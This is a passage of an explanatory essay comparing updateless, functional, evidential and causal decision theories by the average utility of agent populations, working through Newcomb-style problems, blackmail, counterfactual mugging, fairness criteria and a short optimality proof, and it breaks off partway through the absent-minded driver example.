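# Updateless and Functional Decision Theory Compared by Average Utility across Populations of Agents

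## The procedures and the claim about average utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. The usual method is to suppose, for each available action, that the agent takes it, work out how probable each outcome would then be, multiply each probability by how much the agent values that outcome, and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. Most decision theorists accept this, but they disagree about which other facts an agent should imagine changing when it imagines acting differently. A *decision procedure*, a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action, has to include an answer to this question. The differences between the answers hardly matter in everyday choices, but they matter a great deal when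 somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or when another agent reasons exactly as it does.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the standard rivals in academic philosophy. Wei Dai (2009) posted the core of an alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT), on the forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a close relative, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. People who favour UDT or FDT tend to argue from results. They compare the average utility of large groups of agents that face the same problems, where everyone in a given group follows the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the FDT group to do better than both the EDT and CDT groups. Some also claim that UDT, or some form of EDT, does better on average than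 FDT.

### Two test problems

Robert Nozick introduced *Newcomb's problem* to philosophy in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has already made her prediction and left. Dollars stand for utility, so the agent cares about nothing else.

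If the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of agent, then out of a hundred one-boxers, ninety-nine get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing, for an average of $990,000. Out of a hundred two-boxers, ninety-nine get $1,000 and one gets $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000.

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither can influence the other, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, and the payoffs match. Defecting always adds $1,000, as taking box A does in Newcomb's problem, and the million depends on the twin's choice instead of the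 prediction.

### How each procedure chooses

An agent who follows EDT picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Writing V for the utility the agent receives and E for its expected value, she looks for the action *a* that maximises

E(V | observation = *x*, act = *a*)

where the bar means "given". She treats her own act as one more piece of evidence, alongside whatever she has observed. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe beforehand. Given that she takes one box, the chance that it is full is 0.99 and her expected utility is $990,000. Given that she takes both, the chance is 0.01 and her expected utility is $11,000. So she takes one. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger figure in their discussion of EDT, evidently a slip, because they give $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.)

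This verdict holds only for plain EDT, and only for agents who give both acts nonzero probability in advance. An EDT agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing, because it has probability zero for her, so she two-boxes. Some refinements of EDT, including Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" and Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure, also lead to two-boxing. The term "EDT agents" can therefore refer to several different groups.

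A CDT agent cares only about what her act brings about. She maximises

E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

The *do* operator, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to the chosen value, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. The contents of box B are not downstream of the act, so if *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. Any competent predictor can follow that reasoning, so a group of CDT agents averages $11,000.

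FDT keeps the *do* operator but applies it somewhere else. The agent asks which output of her own decision function would lead to the best expected outcome, and maximises

E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* stands for her probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what in the problem. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of the function she runs on her model and her observation *x*. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has built an accurate model of this function, so the prediction depends on its output. If she supposes that the function returns "one box", then under that supposition she takes one box and the chance that the box is full rises to 0.99, while if she supposes that it returns "two boxes", the chance falls to 0.01. She compares $990,000 with $11,000, as the EDT agent did, and takes one box.

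In that formula, the observation appears only as an input to the function. An agent who has seen *x* asks what the function should return when the input is *x*. Unlike EDT and CDT agents, she does not narrow her probabilities down to the worlds in which *x* occurs.

UDT goes a step further. A *policy* is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the *prior* is the set of probabilities she has before making any of them. A UDT agent finds the policy that maximises

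E(U | policy)

on the prior, where U is her utility, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation she has in fact made. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, spells the calculation out. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, compute

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*)

summing over the possible histories *E*, with M(*f*, *E*) as the probability of history *E* if the agent implements *f*. Call the best mapping *f*\*. On receiving input *X*, return *f*\*(*X*). An agent who remembers *f*\* never needs to calculate an expected utility again. In Newcomb's problem, where no observation tells one case from another, the only deterministic policies are "take one box" and "take both", and UDT agents one-box with an average of $990,000.

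A UDT agent does not revise her probabilities when she compares policies, but the policy she chooses can still depend on what she observes. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program has to output the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy is to output the share of red balls among those still in the urn. After one red ball is drawn, the program outputs 4/9 instead of 1/2, as a Bayesian who updates would.

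On Newcomb's problem, the EDT, FDT and UDT groups tie at $990,000 and the CDT group gets far less. The twin prisoner's dilemma divides them in the same way. A CDT agent reasons that she can't affect her twin's choice, so she defects, and both twins get $1,000. The other three cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. An EDT agent takes her own cooperation as evidence of her twin's, while FDT and UDT agents suppose that the same reasoning determines both choices. CDT does worst on both problems, but neither problem shows which of the other three is best.

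### Subjunctive dependence

FDT needs a relation between choice and prediction that is stronger than correlation but does not require the choice to cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call it *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their standard example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. The calculators do not need a common origin, since two species that had never met could discover arithmetic independently and their calculators would still agree. Errors weaken the dependence without eliminating it, so a predictor who is right only 99% of the time still counts.

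If a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The Parisian calculator and another in Tokyo might also both be pink by coincidence. Their colours would then be merely correlated, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one. When a CDT agent imagines a different act, she lets only its effects vary, such as what the scribe writes. An FDT agent also lets the distant calculator's output vary, because that calculator computes the same thing. An EDT agent lets anything vary that she believes correlates with her act, including the colours.

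The notion has a well-known weakness. If a function returns "one box" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so imagining that it returns "two boxes" means imagining something logically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and they describe inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For now they require the graph *G* as an input, so anyone calculating FDT's average utility has to draw the graph by hand. The arrow from decision function to prediction clearly belongs there if the predictor simulates the agent, but this may be less clear if the predictor relies on cruder clues. FDT's choice, and therefore its average utility, can depend on whether the arrow is drawn.

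### The two axes

The procedures differ in more than one way, which makes them harder to compare. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the differences into two axes.

One way the procedures differ is in how the agent supposes that she makes a given choice. A procedure is *evidential* if she conditions on the choice, *causal* if she intervenes on it in an ordinary physical model, and *functional* if she intervenes on it in a model whose arrows also represent logical dependence.

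The other axis is how the agent uses her observations. A procedure is *updateful* if she evaluates actions with probabilities she has updated on her observations. It is *updateless* if she evaluates whole decision rules with her original probabilities. Both changes are necessary. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to build a reasonable problem in which an agent who still conditions on her observation would behave differently merely because she chose a rule instead of an action.

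This axis matters when box B is transparent as well. In this *transparent Newcomb problem*, the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An updateful agent who sees the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, so she would take both boxes. The predictor knows this, so the agent usually finds box B empty. An updateless agent judges the rule "one-box if the box is full" as she would have before seeing the boxes, and so finds it worth following. The updateless agent averages $990,010, and the updateful agent $11,000. The last $10 of the updateless agent's average comes from the one case in a hundred in which the predictor errs, the box is empty, and the agent takes the $1,000.

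Two axes with three and two positions make six procedures. MacDermott and colleagues work out what agents of each kind do:

| Procedure | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
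| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT (updateless) | one box | one box | cooperate |

"Updateless EDT" now means calculating the expected utility of each decision rule conditional on following it, without conditioning on any observation, and then following the rule with the highest expected utility. This needs no graph of logical dependence, so it avoids the problem of impossible suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. As far as they can tell, the two differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the "smoking lesion", in which one bodily defect causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

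The agents in the updateless CDT row do as well as any others in both versions of Newcomb's problem. They still defect against their twins, because in a purely physical model, changing one's own policy does not affect the policy of someone in another room. Being updateless is therefore separate from believing in subjunctive dependence, and an argument for one does not support the other.

UDT has no row of its own. Dai intended it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues note that it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion, and they prefer to read its notion of dependence as the functional one. On that reading, UDT and FDT share the bottom row and cannot differ in average utility. But the classification leaves out that Yudkowsky and Soares's formula varies the function's output for a single observation, whereas UDT varies the outputs for all observations together.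 Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer to vary all the outputs together, so one has to distinguish *action-level* FDT, which follows their formula, from *policy-level* FDT, which follows their footnote. If UDT ever does better than FDT while agreeing with it about what depends on what, the reason must be that UDT varies all the outputs and FDT only one.

### Where the claim comes from

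Philosophers were judging decision procedures by their followers' wealth before UDT and FDT existed. They call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the title of Lewis's 1981 paper. It is based on Newcomb's problem, where EDT agents nearly always become millionaires and CDT agents almost never do.

In his post of August 2009, Dai asks what a program should output, given that other programs may call it or contain something logically equivalent to it. He has it pick the output with the best expected consequences across all the programs it cares about. The post does not describe a population of agents or take an average across them. In February 2010, his *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* replaced the choice of a single output with the choice of an entire mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister formalises this amended version, which LessWrong writers call UDT1.1. It is a short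 step from there to comparing kinds of agent, and the LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory* describes the optimal agent as the one with the best algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly compare agents by "utility achieved", the utility one would expect them to attain on average if they faced a dilemma repeatedly. Their "argument from utility" concerns the transparent Newcomb problem. A good predictor can see that CDT and EDT agents two-box and that FDT agents do not, so CDT and EDT agents almost always face an empty box, FDT agents almost always face a full one, and FDT agents achieve more utility in expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares think their other arguments for FDT get their force from this one. They restrict it to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which procedure led her to do it, and they concede that no procedure does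 best in every conceivable setting. They compare FDT only with CDT and EDT, not with UDT, although they list Dai among those who developed similar ideas.

Part of the explanation is that FDT's developers did not see UDT as a rival. In the LessWrong thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a commenter passes on Soares's account of why they chose a new name. Dai did not endorse the paper's reliance on graphs for reasoning about impossible suppositions and hoped for a method closer to evidential conditioning. Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Another participant complains that FDT as published is a step down from UDT because its formula leaves out the 2010 amendment. This complaint is close to "UDT beats FDT", but it is based on the kinds of problem each procedure can solve, and no one in the thread computes an average.

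In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) objected that "utility achieved" was badly underspecified. He found that Yudkowsky and Soares variously referred to what FDT agents get over their lives, averages over repeated dilemmas, expected utility, and results in practice. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, answered with a single criterion, which he ascribed to UDT, to "evaluate expected utility of policies according to the prior". By that standard UDT gets the highest expected value available on its own prior, which follows almost directly from how a UDT agent chooses. Demski understood the claim for FDT to be that its followers take the actions UDT would select. Where they don't, he mostly did not endorse the claim that FDT does better. On his view, FDT can therefore at best equal UDT.

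The claim about populations appears to have no canonical source. It combines Dai's procedure, Yudkowsky and Soares's measure of average success, and Demski's criterion, and different people seem to have different versions in mind. These versions include at least two distinct claims. "UDT beats FDT" compares agents who may agree entirely about what depends on what but differ in whether they optimise a whole policy or one output at a time. "EDT beats FDT" is about which correlations an agent should take into account, and it could be true or false regardless of one's view on policies.

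The transparent Newcomb problem already counts against the unqualified claim that EDT beats FDT, because ordinary EDT agents average $11,000 in it and FDT agents average about $990,000. Defenders of the claim need either updateless EDT or a different kind of case. MacAskill offers a possible one, in which a predictor knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and fills box B according to the agent's nationality. The predictor runs nothing like the agent's decision function, so on the natural reading of FDT, an FDT agent will take both boxes, while an EDT agent who accepts the correlation as evidence about her own case will take only box B.

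## How a comparison across a population is built

MacAskill's predictor, who puts $1,000,000 in box B for Scots and leaves it empty for the English, seems to favor EDT agents who accept the correlation and take one box. Whether they end up richer depends on how many of them are Scots, which he does not specify. Suppose half of all agents are Scots, and nationality has nothing to do with which procedure an agent follows. Half the EDT agents then get the million and half get nothing, for an average of $500,000. Half the FDT agents also get the million, and all of them take the extra $1,000, so they average $501,000. But if all the EDT agents are Scots and all the FDT agents are English, the EDT agents average $1,000,000 and the FDT agents average $1,000. The averages change because different people follow each procedure, while the procedures themselves stay the same.

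### Four choices and a formula

Any such average depends on four choices. The *entry rule* is the process that puts agents of each kind into the problem, including who meets the predictor, what the predictor does with her prediction and how often she errs. The *assignment* determines which agents follow which procedure. A comparison can assign procedures at random, as in a drug trial, take agents with the procedures they already follow, or imagine one population in which everyone follows FDT and another in which everyone follows EDT. The *reference class* is the set of agents, or of occasions of choice, included in the average. The *weights* determine how much each member of that class counts.

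Write *D* for a procedure, *C* for the reference class, *U*ᵢ for the utility that member *i* receives and *w*ᵢ for that member's weight. The average for *D* is

A(*D*) = E[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] / E[Σ *w*ᵢ]

Both sums run over the members of *C*, and E is the expected value over everything the entry rule leaves to chance, given the assignment. The result is the expected weighted sum of utilities divided by the expected total weight. If the class has a fixed number of members who all count equally, this is the ordinary mean. Taking the two expectations separately matters only when chance affects the total weight.

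A blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much the reference class can matter. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish something damaging, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by paying $1,000. She runs it, and the victim gets a letter, if and only if she predicts that the victim would pay. EDT and CDT agents pay. Suppose she never misses a payer but wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of refusers. Payers always get the letter and lose $1,000. Refusers lose $1,000,000 if they get the letter, but their average loss is only $900. FDT agents therefore refuse, even after getting the letter.

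If *C* contains everyone the blackmailer considers, refusers average −$900 and payers −$1,000, so refusing is $100 better. If *C* contains only the people who receive a letter, the payers' average doesn't change, because they all receive one. Only 0.09% of refusers receive a letter, and the rest lose nothing. The same total loss is therefore divided among far fewer people, and the refusers' average becomes −$900 / 0.0009 = −$1,000,000, which is $999,000 worse than paying.

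The entry rule matters here as well. If the blackmailer's error rate rises to 0.11%, refusers lose $1,100 on average, and paying is better whichever of the two classes one uses. FDT agents then pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, but this would make the expected loss only $110, and FDT agents would go on refusing.)

### Decision problems as functions

Philosophers often state a decision problem by describing one agent's beliefs, values and available actions at the moment of choice. Demski's essay *Coherent Care* calls this description a *decision-point* and argues that it leaves out too much to count as a decision problem. A decision-point suits what he calls the advice stance, in which a good theory gives good advice to anyone who asks, however they came to be in their situation. He prefers the design stance, in which the theorist chooses a procedure to build into an agent and wants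 to see how it performs.

Demski defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions. A decision problem is a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. The world is a record of what happened, and the utility is the score.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, the function takes a procedure *D* and first runs it on the decision-point of an agent who sees that box B is full. It fills the box if *D* one-boxes and leaves it empty otherwise, except that in one case in a hundred it does the opposite. It then runs *D* on the decision-point of an agent who sees what the box now contains, and pays out accordingly. The first run may therefore use an observation that no agent in the final world makes. On Demski's definition, a problem may run *D* on as many decision-points as it needs, but it can't read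 *D*'s source code.

This definition settles most of the four choices. The function is the entry rule. The assignment is uniform because every run uses the same *D*, including the run inside the predictor's head. Each pass through the problem produces one score, so the natural average covers everyone who enters and weights each outcome by its probability. Accepting the definition and averaging the scores therefore means counting the blackmailer's targets who never hear from her. Demski explicitly claims that UDT is optimal only for readers who agree to judge procedures by their average performance on a problem and who accept the more permissive of two conditions he considers for matching an agent's beliefs to the facts.

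A decision-point alone isn't enough to calculate such an average. An agent who sees both boxes full can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, but these payoffs don't determine how many agents of each kind will ever be in her position, and some may be unable to reach it. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is supposed to be evidence of the lesion. But CDT agents all smoke, so in a population of CDT agents smoking isn't evidence of the lesion, and if they know how they choose, they can't believe that the problem's statistics apply to them. Demski quotes Lewis, who thought that decision theory should also guide partly rational agents, including those who lack self-knowledge. Demski answers that designers don't introduce flaws on purpose. Lewis's point seems right about advice, but it doesn't help with computing an average, because one can't average over a population that couldn't exist.

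Demski made a similar demand in 2019, in comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He wrote that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way to "predictably put agents into that scenario". He called this the problem's *construction*, and proposed to judge agents by how well they deal with that construction. Some decision procedures make the scenario impossible, so the construction fails for them, and he thinks this can count in their favour.

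He was responding to a case that MacAskill calls *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor erred once in a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill thinks the agent should obviously take Right, and he counts FDT's recommendation of Left against the theory.

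Dai pointed out in the same thread that the description leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left because it is free, so the predictor leaves the bomb out unless she errs. How the agent would react to a bomb then has no influence on the prediction, so a UDT agent who sees one takes Right. If the simulated agent does see a bomb, agents who would take Right on seeing one almost always face one and pay $100, while agents who would take Left almost always pay nothing. A UDT agent then takes Left, unless she thinks burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill's wording fits both cases, so it doesn't determine what UDT recommends or how well UDT agents do on average.

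The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't think a comparison needs an entry rule. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms in a post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a comment below the post, he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He says selfish CDT agents generally win by that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

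Schwarz's test practically guarantees the result for Newcomb's problem. It treats the contents of the boxes as part of the problem, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more, and CDT agents do better on average however one weights the cases. Demski's definition guarantees UDT's success to much the same degree, so neither result can persuade someone who starts from the other test.

Schwarz also gives an example, *Procreation*, in which the result depends on which agents are assigned which decision procedure. Having children would make the agent miserable, though he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends that the agent procreate, because if it recommended otherwise, he might never have been born. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. That follows if one changes only the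 son's procedure. If the whole family follows CDT, the father has no reason to procreate either, so the better-off CDT son may never be born.

### What "utility achieved" leaves open

Each of the phrases for success that MacAskill collects from Yudkowsky and Soares leaves some of the four choices unmade.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that CDT does better than EDT in some dilemmas and worse in others, measured by utility "on average over time". A single ranking requires weighting the dilemmas by how often they come up. Yudkowsky and Soares give smoking a value of $1,000. If the lesion is equally common in both groups, EDT agents, who refrain, do $1,000 worse than CDT agents whenever they face the smoking lesion problem. In Newcomb's problem they do $979,000 better. So EDT agents are ahead overall unless smoking lesion problems outnumber Newcomb problems by more than 979 to one. FDT agents both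 one-box and smoke, so no weighting of these two problems puts them behind. The phrase "on average over time" also doesn't specify how people come to follow a given decision procedure, and this calculation holds only if the lesion doesn't influence which one they follow.

Other comparisons use the average payoff agents would get if they faced one dilemma repeatedly. This settles the weights, since each repetition presumably counts once, but not the entry rule or the reference class. Each repetition of the transparent Newcomb problem could start before the predictor makes her prediction, in which case one-boxers get rich. Or it could start when the agent sees the full box, in which case two-boxers get $1,001,000 every time and one-boxers get $1,000 less.

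"In expectation" is even vaguer. MacAskill notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify when the agent has the higher expected utility, or which notion of expected utility they mean. Her expectation covers both full and empty boxes before she sees them, but only what she sees afterwards. The phrase therefore leaves the reference class open, and with it the weights, which depend on whose probabilities one uses.

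Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in and on what the parent knows. If his daughter faced opaque boxes filled by a long-dead predictor and he didn't know their contents, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. His knowledge narrows the reference class from everyone who might face such boxes to people whose boxes have these particular contents. He would also prefer any other theory to FDT in a world that burned FDT agents at the stake, which is a point about the entry rule.

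Yudkowsky and Soares also write of what theories "tend to achieve in practice". To compare theories on that basis, the entry rule would have to come from data on how often people meet each kind of problem, which nobody has collected. The assignment would also be harder, because people may not manage to follow the theory they are assigned. MacAskill observes that no human brain could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment, and that he does well on rough rules of thumb. A population of people who try to follow FDT might do much worse than one that succeeds.

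MacAskill also says that FDT's defenders count what an agent would receive in possible worlds other than her own. He objects that EDT and CDT could do well by this measure too, depending on which worlds one may pick. One would have to choose a reference class of worlds and decide how much each world counts.

### Fair problems

MacAskill's list also includes success in "fair" problems. This restriction answers an old complaint that Newcomb's problem is rigged, and that CDT agents do badly in it only because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can rig a problem in favour of any procedure. Their example is *alphabetical decision theory*, the rule of choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most situations, but its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Their high average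 utility in that case is no reason to adopt the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds to whether an agent will take one box, however the agent reaches that decision.

In a *fair* problem, only what the agent does or would do affects the outcome. In an example from *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017), it is fair to pay an agent $10 for choosing X, but unfair to pay her only if she chose X for its place in the alphabet and not if she chose it for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent's beliefs must be accurate and that only her behaviour in the dilemma at hand may count, which excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in some other, hypothetical Newcomb problem. A LessWrong post, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, similarly limits the claim for FDT to problems in which others can simulate the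 agent's actions but know nothing about her decision theory.

Fairness restricts the entry rule, which may depend on agents' behaviour but not on which procedure each agent is assigned. It does not determine the reference class. The blackmail problem is fair by this standard, yet refusers rank either first or last in it depending on which agents are counted.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they don't have a full formal definition of fairness. In a footnote, they describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who takes the same action as the copy. FDT agents always lose this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win it. The punishment depends only on what the agent does, so the game seems to pass the test for fairness, yet it is intuitively unfair to FDT. (Demski's ban on reading source code doesn't exclude it either, since a problem could contain its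 own copy of FDT and compare outputs.) Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare an FDT agent's result in this game with a CDT agent's result in a game against a copy of CDT, but they don't know how to find such counterparts in general. They also have no formal criterion for what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

Schwarz's more serious objection is that the meaning of "depends on" is itself in dispute. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and defenders of EDT will call that the right standard. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. Schwarz can dimly see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. A more careful definition would not remove this difficulty, because whichever kind of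 dependence it used would favor the decision procedure that tracks that kind.

Demski agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares "dropped the ball" here. He replies by changing the setting to one where the question of fairness doesn't come up, the *single-player extensive-form game*. Such a game is a tree of possible courses of events. At some nodes the branch is determined by chance, at others the player chooses it, and every path ends in a utility. Nodes that the player can't tell apart form one information set, and she has to treat them alike. A strategy specifies what she does at each information set.

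In this form, Newcomb's problem has the simulated choice and the real choice in the same information set, with a chance node between them that reverses the prediction 1% of the time. The strategy "one-box" is worth $990,000 to anyone who adopts it, whatever their reason. Such a tree cannot include the reward for alphabetical decision theory, because two players with the same strategy face the same chances of the same payoffs. The game against the copy is no longer biased either. If the copy's move is a fixed part of the tree, every player can avoid it. If it belongs to the player's own information set, every player plays against herself, and the best strategy is to randomise, which avoids punishment half the time.

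Demski describes the setting as too poor to contain unfair problems but still "pretty rich". He says it does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may have left it out because they wanted a more general theory. In this setting, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more in MacAskill's Scots example, because nationality is a chance event that comes before the choice in the tree, and the choice can't change it. If EDT agents do better there because more of them are Scots, that advantage has to come from the assignment, which isn't part of the game, since within the game a procedure's average depends only on the strategy it leads to.

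## Why the best policy on the prior has the highest average

UDT agents do at least as well on average as agents that follow any other procedure, provided that the population matches the prior and a procedure's average utility depends only on the strategy it leads to. The proof takes only a few lines because its assumptions contain most of the substance.

### The proof

Let *s* stand for everything in an agent's case that chance settles, such as how a coin lands or whether a predictor errs, and let *P*(*s*) be its probability on the prior. Let *u*(π, *s*) be the utility of an agent with policy π who meets *s*. This has to include everything that follows from the policy, so if a predictor simulates the agent, or a twin runs the same procedure, *u* assumes that they follow π as well. The expected utility of π on the prior is

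V(π) = Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(π, *s*)

summing over every possible *s*. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. Utility depends on the procedure only through the policy. Two agents with the same policy who meet the same *s* get the same utility, however they arrived at the policy.
2. Entrants meet each *s* with frequency *P*(*s*), whichever procedure they follow.
3. The average covers everyone who enters and counts each of them once.
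4. All agents choose from the same set of policies, one of these policies has the highest V (or ties for it), and UDT agents find it.

Take any procedure *D*, and let π be the policy its followers adopt. By the first assumption, all those who meet *s* receive *u*(π, *s*). By the second, they meet it with frequency *P*(*s*). By the third, their average is

A(*D*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(π, *s*) = V(π)

UDT agents adopt the policy π\* with the highest V, so

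A(UDT) = V(π\*) ≥ V(π) = A(*D*)

The averages are equal if π also has the highest V, and otherwise UDT agents do better. Since *D* could be FDT, FDT agents can tie with UDT agents under these assumptions but can't beat them.

UDT agents follow the policy with the highest V by definition. The substantive claim is that V equals average utility, which depends on the first three assumptions. The first fails if a predictor rewards alphabetical decision theory, the second if all the EDT agents in the population are Scots and all the FDT agents are English, and the third if we average over only the people who receive a blackmail letter.

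The proof depends only on which policy agents choose, not on how they reason. Any agents who choose π\* therefore get the same average utility as UDT agents, including policy-level FDT agents who have the same prior and agree with them about what depends on what. Updateless CDT agents can fail to choose π\* because the function they maximise is not always V, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### Counterfactual mugging

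In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she tells the agent so and asks for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

An agent who has seen tails and updated on it can gain nothing by paying. The coin has landed, and the $10,000 was only ever available on heads. EDT and CDT agents therefore refuse. A UDT agent compares the two policies as they looked before the toss:

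V(pay) = ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

V(refuse) = ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

So the agent pays. Out of a thousand payers, about five hundred receive $10,000 and five hundred lose $100, for an average of $4,950, while refusers average $0. If the predictor is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers, paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 50.5%.

FDT agents pay as well. The agent makes only one choice here, what to do when asked to pay after tails, so varying her output for that observation is the same as varying her whole policy. FDT and UDT agents therefore both average $4,950.

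These averages are expected values, and a small group can be unlucky. If ten payers each have their own coin, they do worse as a group than ten refusers only if every coin lands tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

### Policies that respond to evidence

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that an agent who judges everything by her prior must ignore what she has learned. His example is a choice between two sandwiches. His prior was that he prefers avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility on the prior, and that FDT, as he understands it, would recommend it. But he should obviously choose hummus.

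Demski replied in the comments that the best policy on the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like better. Preferring hummus and preferring avocado are separate information states, and a policy can prescribe a different choice for each. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance that an agent will prefer avocado, and that the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado has an average utility of 0.7, and always choosing hummus 0.3. Choosing the preferred sandwich has an average utility of 1, so a UDT agent who learns that he prefers hummus eats hummus.

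The reply also shows when UDT and ordinary updating agree. Suppose that what happens after each observation *x* depends only on what the agent does after *x*. Then

V(π) = Σ *P*(*x*) E(*u* | *x*, π(*x*))

and she can maximise the sum one term at a time. For each *x*, this means choosing the action with the highest expected utility given *x*, as an updateful agent would. In the sandwich case, what he would have eaten had he liked avocado makes no difference to the hummus he eats now. In counterfactual mugging the sum doesn't split up in this way, because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

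### The absent-minded driver

A policy can also include deliberate randomness. A driver going home at night has two identical turnings ahead. The first leads to a bad area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he stays at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches a turning, he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell which one it is. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the case, and game theorists call this kind of forgetting *absentmindedness*.

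He needs a policy that treats both turnings alike. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. If he continues with probability *p* each time, he gets

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

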